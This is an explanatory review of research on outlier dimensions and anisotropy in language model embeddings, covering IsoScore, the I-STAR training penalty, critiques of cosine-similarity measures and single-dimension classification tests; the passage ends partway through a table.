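# Carsten Eickhoff and William Rudman on outlier dimensions and anisotropy in language models

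## What are anisotropy and outlier dimensions, and how can they be measured?

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a fixed-length list of numbers, which every layer of the model revises to take account of the surrounding text. The list at a given layer is the token's representation, or embedding, at that layer, and each position in the list is a dimension. Google's early model BERT-base and the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 both have 768 dimensions. In many such models, a few dimensions vary far more from token to token than the rest. Researchers call these outlier dimensions, and they call the general unevenness anisotropy.

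Many researchers considered this unevenness a defect. William Rudman, Carsten Eickhoff and their co-authors challenged that view in three papers between 2021 and 2024. Rudman completed a doctorate in computer science at Brown University in 2025, then became a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Texas at Austin. Eickhoff's *Curriculum Vitae* lists Rudman among his doctoral students. Eickhoff taught at Brown before becoming a professor at the University of Tübingen in 2022.

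### Variance, covariance and isotropy

A dimension's mean is its average value over a large number of tokens. Its variance is the average squared distance from that mean, so a dimension that always holds the value 180 has a large mean and zero variance. The covariance of two dimensions measures how strongly they rise and fall together. The covariance matrix, which does not include the means, is a square table with the variances on the diagonal and the covariances everywhere else. For BERT-base, it is 768 by 768.

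A direction is any weighted combination of dimensions and, like a dimension, has a variance. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions that do not covary, and the variances along them are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. *IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) calls a cloud of representations isotropic when its variance is the same in every direction, which makes the covariance matrix a multiple of the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). A round ball of points is isotropic, and points along a line are as anisotropic as possible.

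Anisotropy can occur without an outlier dimension. Suppose two dimensions each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8. Neither dimension stands out, yet the variance is 1.8 along the diagonal between them and only 0.2 perpendicular to it. With an outlier dimension, the excess variance lies along one of the coordinate axes. Rudman and Eickhoff later set the threshold for an outlier dimension at five times the average variance. Other researchers identify outlier dimensions by the size of a model's weights or by a dimension's effect on similarity scores, so the term does not always refer to the same dimensions in different papers.

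### Why anisotropy looked like a defect

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words in each layer of BERT, GPT-2 and an older model, ELMo. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two representations, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If representations pointed evenly in all directions, the average would be 0. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh concluded that the representations occupy a "narrow cone", now the best-known image of anisotropy, which generally gets narrower in higher layers. The result was surprising because older word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers, had worked better after researchers made them more isotropic. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) recount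 in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* that other researchers argued that anisotropy obscures linguistic information and hurts performance.

The cone turned out to depend on very few dimensions. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension, so each dimension's contribution can be calculated. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) did this for GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, and found that between one and five "rogue dimensions" often dominate. In layer 11 of XLNet, a single dimension supplied 99.6% of the average similarity between random tokens. When they removed one dimension from layer 11 of BERT, the new similarities accounted for less than 5% of the variation in the old ones. The rogue dimensions had high variance and means far from zero. In XLNet's last layer, one averaged 180, while the other dimensions averaged about −0.08. Subtracting each dimension's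 mean and dividing by its standard deviation brought the similarities closer to human judgments in almost all layers.

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, found that ablating a few outlier dimensions (setting them to zero) seriously damages the model. Each layer of BERT ends with a step called LayerNorm, which multiplies every dimension by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. The researchers looked for dimensions in which both the scale and the bias were at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two, numbers 308 and 381. Zeroing their 48 LayerNorm weights, out of the model's 110 million, raised the error in predicting missing words, measured as cross-entropy, from 2.30 to 4.53. Zeroing random pairs of dimensions raised it only to 2.31.

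Kovaleva and colleagues then tried fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a particular task. One task was MNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Zeroing the two dimensions after fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 27.9 points, from 84.1%, while zeroing them before fine-tuning lowered it by 1.4 points. So a fine-tuned model depends on these dimensions, but a model can learn the task almost as well without them.

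This is in tension with another finding by Timkey and van Schijndel, who zeroed rogue dimensions in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet and saw very little change in the predictions. But they zeroed a dimension in one layer at a time, while Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed it in every layer at once, and the two groups chose their dimensions by different criteria.

In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) found that the size of the values in BERT's two outlier dimensions correlates with how often a token occurs in the training data. To test whether frequency causes outliers, they trained a smaller BERT from scratch on ordinary sentences, and again on text in which they had replaced many of the frequent tokens with rare ones. Removing an outlier from the model trained on ordinary sentences lowered its MNLI score by 12.7 points,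 while removing the worst outlier from the other model lowered its score by only 2.4. The altered text also produced a worse model overall, which complicates the comparison, but the result supports frequency as a contributing cause.

Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, trace anisotropy in general to early training. They argue that frequent tokens settle into tight clusters, and that the strongest updates then reinforce a few directions in which the representations already vary. They found supporting evidence in ten models, though it was weaker in the EuroBERT family, and they caution that this local account does not explain how later training reshapes the representations.

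### Why average cosine similarity does not measure isotropy

Much of the case against anisotropy relied on average cosine similarity. Rudman and colleagues object that this measure mostly reflects where the embeddings are centered, not how their variance is spread across dimensions.

Average cosine similarity can be high even when a cloud of points is perfectly isotropic. If the cloud has d independent dimensions, each with mean 10 and variance 1, its covariance matrix is the identity matrix, so it is perfectly isotropic. Each dimension adds about 10 × 10 = 100 to the dot product of two random points, for a total of about 100d. Each dimension also adds about 10² + 1 = 101 to the squared length of a point, so the product of the two lengths is about 101d. The cosine similarity is therefore about 100/101, or 0.99, which is usually read as a sign of an extremely narrow cone. Subtracting the mean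 from every point lowers the average to about 0 without changing the variances.

Average cosine similarity can also miss anisotropy. A two-dimensional cloud of points centered at zero, with variance 75 along one axis and 1 along the other, is nearly a line, but its average cosine similarity is 0 because pairs pointing the same way cancel out pairs pointing in opposite ways. Real models do have means far from zero. Rudman and colleagues found dimension means ranging from −32.36 to 198.19 in GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text.

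Ethayarajh's paper defines isotropy as uniformity of direction, not of variance. The vectors for two random words in GPT-2's last layer point in almost the same direction from the origin, which matters to anyone comparing words by raw cosine similarity. This doesn't imply that the variance is uneven or that the model leaves most of its dimensions unused. An average cosine similarity of 0 also doesn't establish that directions are uniform, as the near-line example shows.

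Recent experiments on larger models confirm that average cosine similarity and IsoScore, the measure that Rudman and colleagues propose, can each change with little or no change in the other. In *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, Meyer and Buys (2026) continued training nine Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models on text in ten African languages. Penalizing average cosine similarity lowered it by 0.69 in the last layer of Qwen3 8B but left IsoScore unchanged to three decimal places. I-STAR, a training penalty based on a variant of IsoScore, raised the IsoScore of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.027, while cosine similarity fell by only 0.05.

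The older measure is still in use. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) gauges anisotropy by averaging cosine similarity over 10,000 random pairs. It does this to check whether raw cosine similarities are trustworthy, and the average is reasonable for that purpose. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) notes that researchers have no universally agreed metric.

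### How IsoScore works

IsoScore runs from 0, when all the variance lies in one direction, to 1, when it is perfectly even. The calculation has seven steps.

1. Take a large set of representations with d dimensions.
2. Rotate them with PCA, so that the axes follow the uncorrelated directions.
3. Compute the variance along each axis. These are the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d.
4. Rescale this list of variances so that its Euclidean length is √d, the length of a list of d ones.
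5. Measure the distance from the rescaled list to the list of ones and divide by √(2(d − √d)), the largest distance possible. The result is the isotropy defect, δ.
6. Convert the defect into a number of dimensions in use: k = (d − δ²(d − √d))² / d.
7. Rescale so that one dimension in use gives 0 and d dimensions give 1: IsoScore = (k − 1)/(d − 1).

Some algebra reduces all this to a much shorter formula. Define

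P = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

After step 4 the squares of the rescaled variances add up to d, and the rescaled variances themselves add up to √(dP). The squared distance in step 5 is therefore d − 2√(dP) + d, or 2(d − √(dP)), which gives δ² = (d − √(dP))/(d − √d). Substitute this into step 6 and the expression inside the outer brackets becomes √(dP). Its square divided by d is P. So k is simply P, and

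IsoScore = (P − 1)/(d − 1).

Physicists and neuroscientists call P the participation ratio. If k directions share the variance equally and the others have none, P equals k. If those k directions have unequal shares, P is between 1 and k. For two dimensions with variances 3 and 1, P is 16/10 = 1.6, and Rudman and colleagues report about 1.61 from sampled points.

Rudman and Eickhoff's later paper gives a larger example with 768 uncorrelated dimensions, four with variances of 10, 6, 4 and 4 and the other 764 with a variance of 1. The variances add up to 788 and their squares to 932, so P = 788²/932, or about 666, and the score is 665/767, or about 0.87. Rudman and Eickhoff report 0.86, computed from 250,000 sampled points. Sampling error makes the estimated variances slightly more uneven than the true ones, which should lower the score to about 0.865. Four dimensions with 4 to 10 times the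 variance of the others therefore lower the score by only about 0.13 from its maximum of 1.

### Six tests and four models

Rudman and colleagues compared IsoScore with four existing measures on artificial data, using six properties that they think any measure of isotropy must have.

| Required property | Test data | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the mean | 10 dimensions with equal variances, mean moved from 0 to 20 | Fails |
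| Ignores overall scale | 5 dimensions with equal variances, all multiplied by up to 25 | Fails |
| Falls as one variance grows | 10 dimensions, one variance raised from 1 to 75 | Fails |
| Ignores rotation | Two correlated dimensions, rotated by 120° and 240° | Passes |
| Rises in step with the dimensions used | 25 dimensions, of which 1 to 25 have variance 1 and the rest 0 | Fails |
| Reflects the whole cloud | A line running through a ball, in varying proportions | Fails |

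Only IsoScore passed all six tests. The first five results are unsurprising given the short formula, because P depends only on the relative sizes of the eigenvalues. The tests restate the covariance definition of isotropy, so passing them is good evidence that IsoScore fits that definition, but no evidence that isotropy in this sense matters for language models.

The sixth test is harder to justify. Rudman and colleagues ask for a score of 0.5 when the line and the ball contribute equal numbers of points. If both have the same center, the formula gives that score only when the variance along the line is three times the ball's variance in any one direction. A longer line lowers the score, so whether the score is 0.5 depends on the line length the experimenter chooses.

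They then applied the measure to every layer of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT (a compressed BERT) on WikiText-2, and every score was below 0.18. In 768 dimensions, a score of 0.18 corresponds to a P of about 139. A single dimension with 65 times the variance of each of the others is enough to produce that score, although it holds only about 8% of the total variance. They add that the representations of GPT and GPT-2 do not evenly use "even" one dimension. Since P cannot fall below 1, this must mean that P is close to 1 and that most of the variance lies along a single direction.

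The models were very anisotropic, more so than earlier work had suggested. But Rudman and colleagues found no significant fall in IsoScore from the earlier layers to the later ones, whereas studies based on cosine similarity had reported that anisotropy grew with depth. The low scores also don't show that the embeddings form a cone, because IsoScore is based on the covariance matrix, which doesn't determine the shape of a cloud of points. A ball and a cube, for example, can both score 1.

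Their side remark that sampling noise explains why their results differ from earlier ones is less convincing. Their average cosine similarities made the models look much more isotropic than earlier papers had reported, and they used 250,000 pairs where others had used as few as 1,000. But the average of 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of at most about 0.03, which is too small to explain a large gap.

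IsoScore also cannot identify outlier dimensions. Rotation does not change the score, so it is the same whether the excess variance lies along one coordinate axis or along a mixture of hundreds of dimensions. Finding an outlier dimension requires checking the variances of the individual dimensions. A low score does not necessarily mean that a model is bad. Rudman and colleagues suspected that making representations even less isotropic could improve performance, and they proposed using IsoScore during fine-tuning to penalize isotropy.

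## Does spreading variance more evenly improve a language model?

Rudman and Eickhoff tested their suspicion in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024. They fine-tuned three small models with an added penalty that could raise or lower isotropy. Lowering it usually improved performance, mostly by less than one point, and raising it was never the best setting.

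### How the penalty works

Models train on small batches of examples, and IsoScore is unreliable on small batches. A batch of n points can vary in at most n − 1 directions. When n is no larger than the number of dimensions, some of the measured variances must be zero, even if all the true ones are equal. For normally distributed data, the participation ratio P measured on n points is roughly

P_batch ≈ 1 / (1/P + 1/n).

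In the earlier example with 768 dimensions, a sample of 700 points lowers P from about 666 to 341 and IsoScore from 0.87 to 0.44. With 100 points, IsoScore falls to 0.11.

IsoScore* corrects this with shrinkage, an established statistical method that mixes an unstable covariance matrix with a more reliable one. Rudman and Eickhoff calculate the reliable matrix, Σ_S, from 250,000 token embeddings of the training data, and update it after every epoch (one pass through that data). For a batch with covariance matrix Σ_X, they use the mixture

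Σ = (1 − ζ)Σ_X + ζΣ_S,

where ζ is between 0 and 1. The score then follows from the eigenvalues of Σ, exactly as in IsoScore. At ζ = 0, IsoScore* is the same as IsoScore, and at ζ = 1 the batch has no influence. The paper's algorithm has the weights in this order, although a formula in its main text reverses them.

Rudman and Eickhoff also say that IsoScore* is differentiable, as a training penalty must be, and that IsoScore is not, because it reads off the diagonal of a matrix. This is a mistake, because reading off a diagonal is a linear operation and therefore differentiable. P can also be computed without PCA, since the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the covariance matrix's diagonal entries, and their squares add up to the sum of all its squared entries. The real advance in IsoScore* is the shrinkage.

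The training penalty, I-STAR, adds the score to the usual loss:

L = L_CE + λ(1 − IsoScore*).

L_CE is the cross-entropy on the task. Training lowers L, so a positive λ rewards isotropy and a negative λ rewards anisotropy.

I-STAR pools the token embeddings from all layers and computes a single isotropy score for them. Pooling supplies more points, but the pooled covariance matrix also includes the differences between the layers' means. The penalty can therefore change when those means move apart, even if isotropy within each layer stays the same.

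### Results on nine tasks

Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT (a lighter relative of BERT) on nine tasks, including sentiment classification, paraphrase detection and question answering. They tried λ values of −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5, and averaged results over five random seeds. The best λ was negative in all 27 combinations of model and task. The table compares I-STAR at its best setting with ordinary fine-tuning, using F1 scores for question answering.

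| Model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Average change (points) | Tasks where the best λ was −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 6 | 1 | 2 | +0.50 | 8 |
| BERT | 8 | 0 | 1 | +0.31 | 6 |
| DistilBERT | 7 | 0 | 2 | +0.25 | 5 |

I-STAR did better in 21 of the 27 comparisons, 18 of them by less than one point. Its largest gain was 1.23 points, for DistilBERT on RTE, a small dataset that, like MNLI, tests inference between sentences. Its largest loss was 1.15 points, for DistilBERT on QNLI, a task of judging whether a passage answers a question. Without shrinkage, performance on RTE was 3.85% lower for ALBERT, 6.19% lower for BERT and 0.76% lower for DistilBERT than with the best ζ.

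The results give good evidence that rewarding anisotropy works better than rewarding isotropy in this setting. If the sign of λ made no difference, 27 negative values in a row would be extremely unlikely, even allowing for the repeated use of the same three models. Performance also tended to fall as isotropy rose, most clearly on RTE, question answering and STS-B, where the model predicts a graded similarity score. ALBERT showed no clear trend on two other tasks.

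However, a positive λ has more room to change isotropy than a negative one, because the models in the IsoScore paper all scored below 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the harm from positive values may come from pushing a pre-trained model far from where it started.

The evidence that I-STAR beats ordinary fine-tuning is weaker. The six values of λ did not include zero, and in 19 of 27 cases the best value was −1, the negative value closest to zero. In 10 of the 21 cases where I-STAR did better, the gap was smaller than the larger of the two methods' standard deviations across seeds.

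I-STAR also had more chances to do well. Every method shared a search over batch size, learning rate and number of epochs, but I-STAR had 24 further combinations of λ and ζ. For BERT on RTE, the five seeds had a standard deviation of 0.70 points, so their average has a standard error of about 0.31. If 24 settings were equally good and their errors independent, the best would beat the true average by about 0.6 points through luck alone. I-STAR's lead on this task was 0.29 points. This calculation applies if Rudman and Eickhoff reported the same runs they used to choose the settings. New runs would remove this luck, though the chosen settings might still suit only those particular test examples.

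When I-STAR rewarded isotropy, most of the change occurred in the early layers, and the later layers stayed highly anisotropic. Rudman and Eickhoff take this as further evidence that the model's decisions depend on anisotropy in the last layers. But the penalty uses one score pooled across layers, so training can satisfy it by changing whichever layers are easiest to change. The experiment therefore never tested a model with isotropic late layers. When they applied I-STAR to one layer at a time on a grammatical acceptability task, they found no consistent pattern.

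Rudman and Eickhoff concede that a study of fine-tuning may not settle whether isotropy is inherently harmful. Fine-tuning forces large changes on a model in few steps, and a model that was isotropic throughout pre-training might behave differently. They suggest using I-STAR in pre-training to find out.

### Why CosReg moves the mean

They also tested CosReg, a penalty from 2019 that was supposed to increase isotropy by lowering average cosine similarity. It rescales each of the M embeddings in a batch to length 1, adds up the dot products of all pairs of different embeddings, and divides by M².

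The sum of dot products over all pairs, including each vector with itself, equals the squared length of the vectors' sum. The CosReg penalty is therefore

‖m‖² − 1/M,

where m is the mean of the rescaled embeddings. It reaches its minimum whenever m is zero. A model can get there by shifting its embeddings until they point evenly around the origin, and a shift leaves the covariance matrix unchanged.

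CosReg changed the mean, particularly in one dimension, but the last layers still had IsoScore* values of 0.004 to 0.007 after training on a sentiment task. CosReg did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in 20 of 27 cases. The comparison with I-STAR is uneven, since CosReg had a single fixed λ and acted only on the last layer. Still, earlier results with CosReg are not evidence about isotropy in the covariance sense.

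### Why might anisotropy help?

One of Rudman and Eickhoff's three explanations comes from research on stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the best change to a model's weights from a small batch of training examples. The errors in these estimates are anisotropic, and that anisotropy can help training escape poor solutions. The connection to I-STAR is only an analogy, because these errors affect the model's weights, while I-STAR changes the variance of its representations.

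Another explanation is intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe a cloud of points locally. Rudman and Eickhoff estimated it with TwoNN, which compares each point's distances to its two nearest neighbors. On a surface of dimension D, the second neighbor is more than twice as far away as the first for a fraction 2^(−D) of the points, which is half of them on a line but about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. Other researchers had linked lower intrinsic dimension in late layers to better performance, and I-STAR lowered it when λ was negative and raised it when λ was positive. Intrinsic dimension is distinct from isotropy, since points spread evenly around a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1 but are perfectly isotropic in the plane. Because I-STAR changed both properties, the experiment doesn't show which one affected performance.

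Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024) give the most developed explanation in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*. They argue that a cloud of points cannot be isotropic and also have well-defined clusters. A classifier works best when examples with the same label are close together and examples with different labels are far apart. According to their derivation, isotropy requires all distances to be large, including those within a class.

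That conclusion is too strong. Four tight clusters at the corners of a square are perfectly separated, and their variance is the same in every direction, so their IsoScore is 1. The derivation misses such cases because it drops the denominator of a cosine, as Mickus and colleagues acknowledge. This leaves only total variance, which does not depend on how evenly the variance is spread.

A narrower version does hold. Perfect clustering forces strong anisotropy when there are far fewer classes than dimensions, as is usual in fine-tuning. If each of k classes shrinks to a single point, the representations vary in at most k − 1 directions, so P is at most k − 1. With five classes and 768 dimensions, IsoScore cannot exceed 3/767, or about 0.004. A similar argument applies to graded scores, because predicting one number requires only one direction.

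Mickus and colleagues also trained embeddings directly on four classification tasks. Clustering improved as IsoScore fell, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98. But any two quantities that move steadily in opposite directions during training will be strongly correlated, and the experiment used no held-out data. Mickus and colleagues note that their theory covers only linear classifiers. They add that rewarding isotropy could be reasonable, because it would keep representations from becoming tied to one set of classes.

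### Evidence from larger language models

Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropy Cliffs*, measured IsoScore in five Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Eickhoff and Rudman are co-authors, so this is not an independent test. The models answered multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks without fine-tuning, and the researchers recorded the representation of each prompt's last token. Isotropy was very low throughout, rising from about 0.004 in the early layers to a peak of about 0.012, then dropping sharply from one layer to the next. At the drop, the representations clustered by correct answer.

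Models whose IsoScore dropped more tended to have higher accuracy. Across all the models, the rank correlation between the change in log IsoScore and accuracy was −0.84, although the abstract omits the minus sign. The change in intrinsic dimension had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.03), which is evidence against intrinsic dimension as the explanation.

Much of the correlation seems to come from differences between benchmarks. Isotropy usually rose slightly on MMLU-Pro, the hardest of the four, and fell a lot on ARC-Easy, which is easier. Within ARC-Easy, Qwen3-8B answered 92% to 94% of questions correctly in every format, although the reported change in isotropy ranged from −0.37 to −0.73. The size of the drop may mainly show whether the model has found an answer.

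To test for causation, Coskun and colleagues removed the ten principal components with the highest variance in the layer just after the drop. This raised IsoScore and lowered accuracy by 3 points (Qwen3-8B) to 38 points (Qwen2.5-3B). Removing the top ten components in any of the three preceding layers lowered accuracy by at most 7 points.

But the ten components held 43% to 73% of the variance after the drop, and removing them also destroyed the answer clusters. The intervention deleted information as well as evening out the variance, so we can't tell whether evenness caused the damage. Shrinking the ten components without deleting them would be a better test. When the researchers added the components instead, isotropy fell in all five models, but accuracy changed by less than one point and improved in only one model. This doesn't support the idea that making a working model more anisotropic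 improves it.

The right amount of isotropy may depend on the task. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, studied models that produce different embeddings of the same text depending on the instruction. On 10,000 Wikipedia texts, one model, gte-Qwen2, had an average IsoScore of 0.005 with instructions for classification and 0.078 with instructions for search queries or for judging similarity. It also lost little classification accuracy when the researchers kept only 8 of its 3,584 dimensions. Performance on search and similarity tasks fell much more after such cuts, plausibly because these tasks rely on fine distinctions between many texts. The study describes how models trained for these purposes behave, but it didn't change isotropy while holding everything else fixed, so it can't show which level is best.

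In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 models from scratch, with 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings. They mostly examined the unembedding matrix, the weights that convert a final representation into a score for each possible next token. The rank correlation between this matrix's IsoScore and loss was −0.28, but only 0.02 after they controlled for training settings such as batch size and weight decay. The formula they give for IsoScore is based on entropy, unlike the original. If 139 of 768 directions share all the variance equally, the original score is 0.18 and theirs is 0.74.

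Kulkarni and colleagues also measured the effective rank of the final-layer representations, a related measure of how evenly variance is spread. Higher rank correlated with higher loss (0.77), but this correlation also almost disappeared after the same controls (−0.12). They conclude that geometry mainly reflects how a model was trained. Their results are observational and come from small models, so they do not rule out an effect from changing isotropy directly.

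*On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (Li, Livescu and colleagues, 2025) reports results that seem to suggest the opposite. The researchers measured the average cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) between final-layer representations in Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Phi models. Passages with more widely dispersed representations had lower perplexity, meaning the models predicted their words better. The researchers also trained GPT-2 small with a penalty that pushed representations apart. After 1,000 steps, this lowered perplexity from 111.3 to 108.2 at one learning rate and from 83.0 to 82.0 at another.

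This penalty is CosReg, apart from a constant and a small change of scale. CosReg hurt most fine-tuned models, but this result shows that it can help slightly early in training from scratch. The result doesn't show that more even variance helps, because the penalty acts on the mean of the rescaled embeddings. Li and colleagues also found that even contexts followed by the same ten words moved further apart as a Llama model trained. Predicting the next token requires a model to separate an enormous number of contexts, so squeezing representations into a few clusters is less useful than it is for a classifier with two labels.

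### Isotropy as a goal in image models

The strongest recent case for isotropy comes from image models. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) train a model to give similar embeddings to different views of the same image, such as two crops. The model could meet this goal by giving every image the same embedding. To prevent this, they add a penalty, SIGReg, that pushes the embeddings toward an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same bell curve in every direction.

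They argue that this shape is the best choice when nobody knows what the embeddings will be used for. If someone fits a linear model to embeddings with variances λ₁, …, λ_d, the total variance of the fitted coefficients is proportional to 1/λ₁ + … + 1/λ_d. For a fixed sum of the λs, this is smallest when they are all equal. With variances of 1 and 1 the sum of reciprocals is 2, and with 1.8 and 0.2 it is about 5.6. But the argument has a gap. Ordinary least squares makes the same predictions in both cases, because rescaling a dimension only rescales its coefficient.

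Their other argument is about linear models with a penalty on large coefficients. The penalty makes low-variance directions harder to use, so for any anisotropic embedding there is some task on which an isotropic one would have less bias. But Das and Chaudhari (2026) point out in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that this is a claim about the worst case. If a task depends on a high-variance direction, anisotropy helps. This fits the results from language models, because fine-tuning has a known task and can put the variance in the directions that task needs.

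Isotropy can also help a model that fails to train. *Weak-SIGReg* (2026) describes a simpler penalty on the covariance matrix that raised an image classifier's accuracy on the CIFAR-100 dataset from 20.73% to 72.02%. The original training run had collapsed, so the result is little evidence that the penalty would help models that already train well.

Das and Chaudhari also found that SIGReg enforces isotropy only weakly. In batches of 256 embeddings with 64 dimensions, it could accept embeddings that varied in only 48 dimensions. Despite the title of their paper, their method makes the directions of the embeddings more uniform. They reject only the further requirement that an embedding's length be independent of its direction. On a set of 100 image classes, SIGReg reached 78.9% accuracy. A stricter penalty that included this requirement reached 80.0%, and dropping the requirement raised accuracy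 to 81.0%.

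## What does a single outlier dimension encode?

In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) asked whether a single outlier dimension is enough to separate two classes. A model needs only one direction along which the classes differ, but that direction can mix hundreds of dimensions. In GPT-2, a single outlier dimension classified sentences nearly as accurately as all 768 dimensions. In BERT and RoBERTa, the dimension with the highest variance did much worse, although some other dimension usually did well.

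### The one-dimension test

The study appeared at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, and covers eight models. BERT, DistilBERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa are encoders, which process a whole text at once. GPT-2 and three Pythia models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, are decoders, which process text from left to right.

Rudman and colleagues fine-tuned each model on five tasks, each with two possible answers. In SST-2, the model judges whether a movie review is positive or negative. In MRPC and QQP, it judges whether two sentences, or two questions from the website Quora, mean the same thing. QNLI and RTE are inference tasks that also appeared in the I-STAR experiments. With four random seeds, this came to 160 training runs. The test after each run had four steps.

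1. Compute the last-layer embeddings of 500 training sentences. Find the dimension with the highest variance, the principal outlier dimension, and its mean.
2. Try 201 thresholds, from 50 below the mean to 50 above it in steps of 0.5. Sentences above the threshold get one label and the rest get the other.
3. Keep the threshold that is most accurate on training data, swapping the two labels if that works better.
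4. Classify the validation sentences by comparing this one number with the threshold.

The rule can't combine weak clues from several dimensions, so it is a demanding test. But the number comes from the last layer, after the model has processed the whole sentence. A high score shows that the answer is available in that dimension, though the knowledge needed to work it out may be spread across the rest of the model.

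### How well the principal outlier works

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five tasks. The relative drop is the loss in accuracy divided by the accuracy of the full model.

| Model | All dimensions | Principal outlier | Average relative drop | Best single dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.90 | 79.66 | 2.85% | 79.91 |
| ALBERT | 85.38 | 80.13 | 6.12% | 83.67 |
| Pythia-160M | 80.06 | 74.71 | 7.48% | 76.24 |
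| Pythia-410M | 84.69 | 75.02 | 11.44% | 81.88 |
| Pythia-70M | 76.23 | 65.84 | 12.58% | 67.60 |
| BERT | 83.58 | 69.43 | 16.33% | 82.21 |
| DistilBERT | 80.48 | 63.94 | 19.12% | 76.62 |
| RoBERTa | 88.17 | 71.21 | 19.23% | 87.66 |

The clearest success is GPT-2 on SST-2, which scored 91.77% with all its dimensions and 91.69% with one, a relative drop of 0.09%. The validation set has 872 sentences, so the average difference is less than one correctly classified sentence.

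Rudman and colleagues conclude that the principal outlier can complete tasks in GPT-2, ALBERT, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but usually not in the other four models. It is doubtful that Pythia-410M belongs in the first group. The figures for Pythia-410M (11.44%) and RoBERTa (19.23%) are drops in average accuracy, whereas those for the other models are averages of the drops on the five tasks. Averaging the five drops gives 12.62% for Pythia-410M and 18.58% for RoBERTa. By this measure, Pythia-410M does no better than Pythia-70M, although the two models fail on different tasks. Pythia-410M's principal outlier works well on SST-2, QNLI and QQP but is no better than guessing on RTE and MRPC.

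Relative drops can also look small because the full model was barely better than guessing. Pythia-70M drops only 2.12% on RTE, but the full model's accuracy there was 55.14%. On MRPC, always giving the more common answer scores 68.38%. GPT-2 falls from 78.92% to 74.08% on this task, which is a relative drop of 6.13% but a loss of 46% of its lead over that baseline. Pythia-160M (68.26%) and Pythia-410M (63.28%) fall below the baseline. On RTE, Pythia-410M's principal outlier scores 47.66%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

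All of Pythia-410M's scores are multiples of 1/128, to within rounding, probably because each score covers only 128 answers, for example 32 sentences for each of the four seeds. If so, an accuracy near 50% would have a standard error of about 4.4 points, so 47.66% is consistent with guessing. The model's most striking result, no drop on QNLI, would mean 117 correct answers out of 128 in both conditions.

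### Other dimensions can do better

When Rudman and colleagues gave every dimension its own threshold, they found dimensions in the weaker models that performed much better than the principal outlier. On QNLI, BERT's largest outlier loses 22.66% relative to the full model, but its fifth-largest loses only 0.56%. RoBERTa's best dimension loses 1.01% on the same task, compared with 35.67% for its principal outlier. Averaged over tasks, the best single dimension comes within about 5% of the full model for every model except Pythia-70M. Individual dimensions in BERT and RoBERTa do encode the label, but the dimension with the highest variance is often not one of them.

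In seven cases the best dimension beat the full model. Five of these are on RTE, which has only 277 validation examples, and the other two involve Pythia-410M. If the researchers chose the best dimension by its validation score, luck could explain some of these results. Random guessing on RTE, averaged over four seeds, gives an accuracy with a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the highest of 768 independent random scores would be about 55%. DistilBERT's best dimension, one of the seven that beat the full model, scored 55.69%.

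Dimensions with more variance were generally more accurate, except on RTE and MRPC, where the relationship was weak or absent for several models. The fixed thresholds may contribute to this pattern. If a dimension has a standard deviation of 0.1, thresholds spaced 0.5 apart are five standard deviations apart, so only the mean is a useful threshold. The mean works better when the two classes are equally common, which they aren't in MRPC.

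A dimension can also encode the label without being an outlier. On QQP, using only RoBERTa's best dimension reduced performance by just 2.03%. That dimension was at the 90th percentile of variance, so about 77 others varied more. Only 64 of RoBERTa's dimensions qualified as outliers on any task or seed, so this one was probably not among them.

Other studies suggest that such redundancy is common. Tsukagoshi and Sasano found that gte-Qwen2 averaged 76.34 on classification tasks with two dimensions, while the older model E5-large averaged 75.69 with all 1,024. *Few Dimensions are Enough* (2025) reports redundancy in fine-tuned BERT, based on predictions from arbitrary pairs of dimensions. If a model copies the answer into many dimensions, finding it in an outlier is weak evidence that outliers are special.

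### Do outliers survive fine-tuning?

Rudman and colleagues also say that the outlier dimensions of a pre-trained model remain outliers after fine-tuning, whatever the task or seed. The evidence is strongest for GPT-2, whose top three outliers were the same before and after.

| Model | Outliers before | Outliers after | Highest variance before | Highest variance after |
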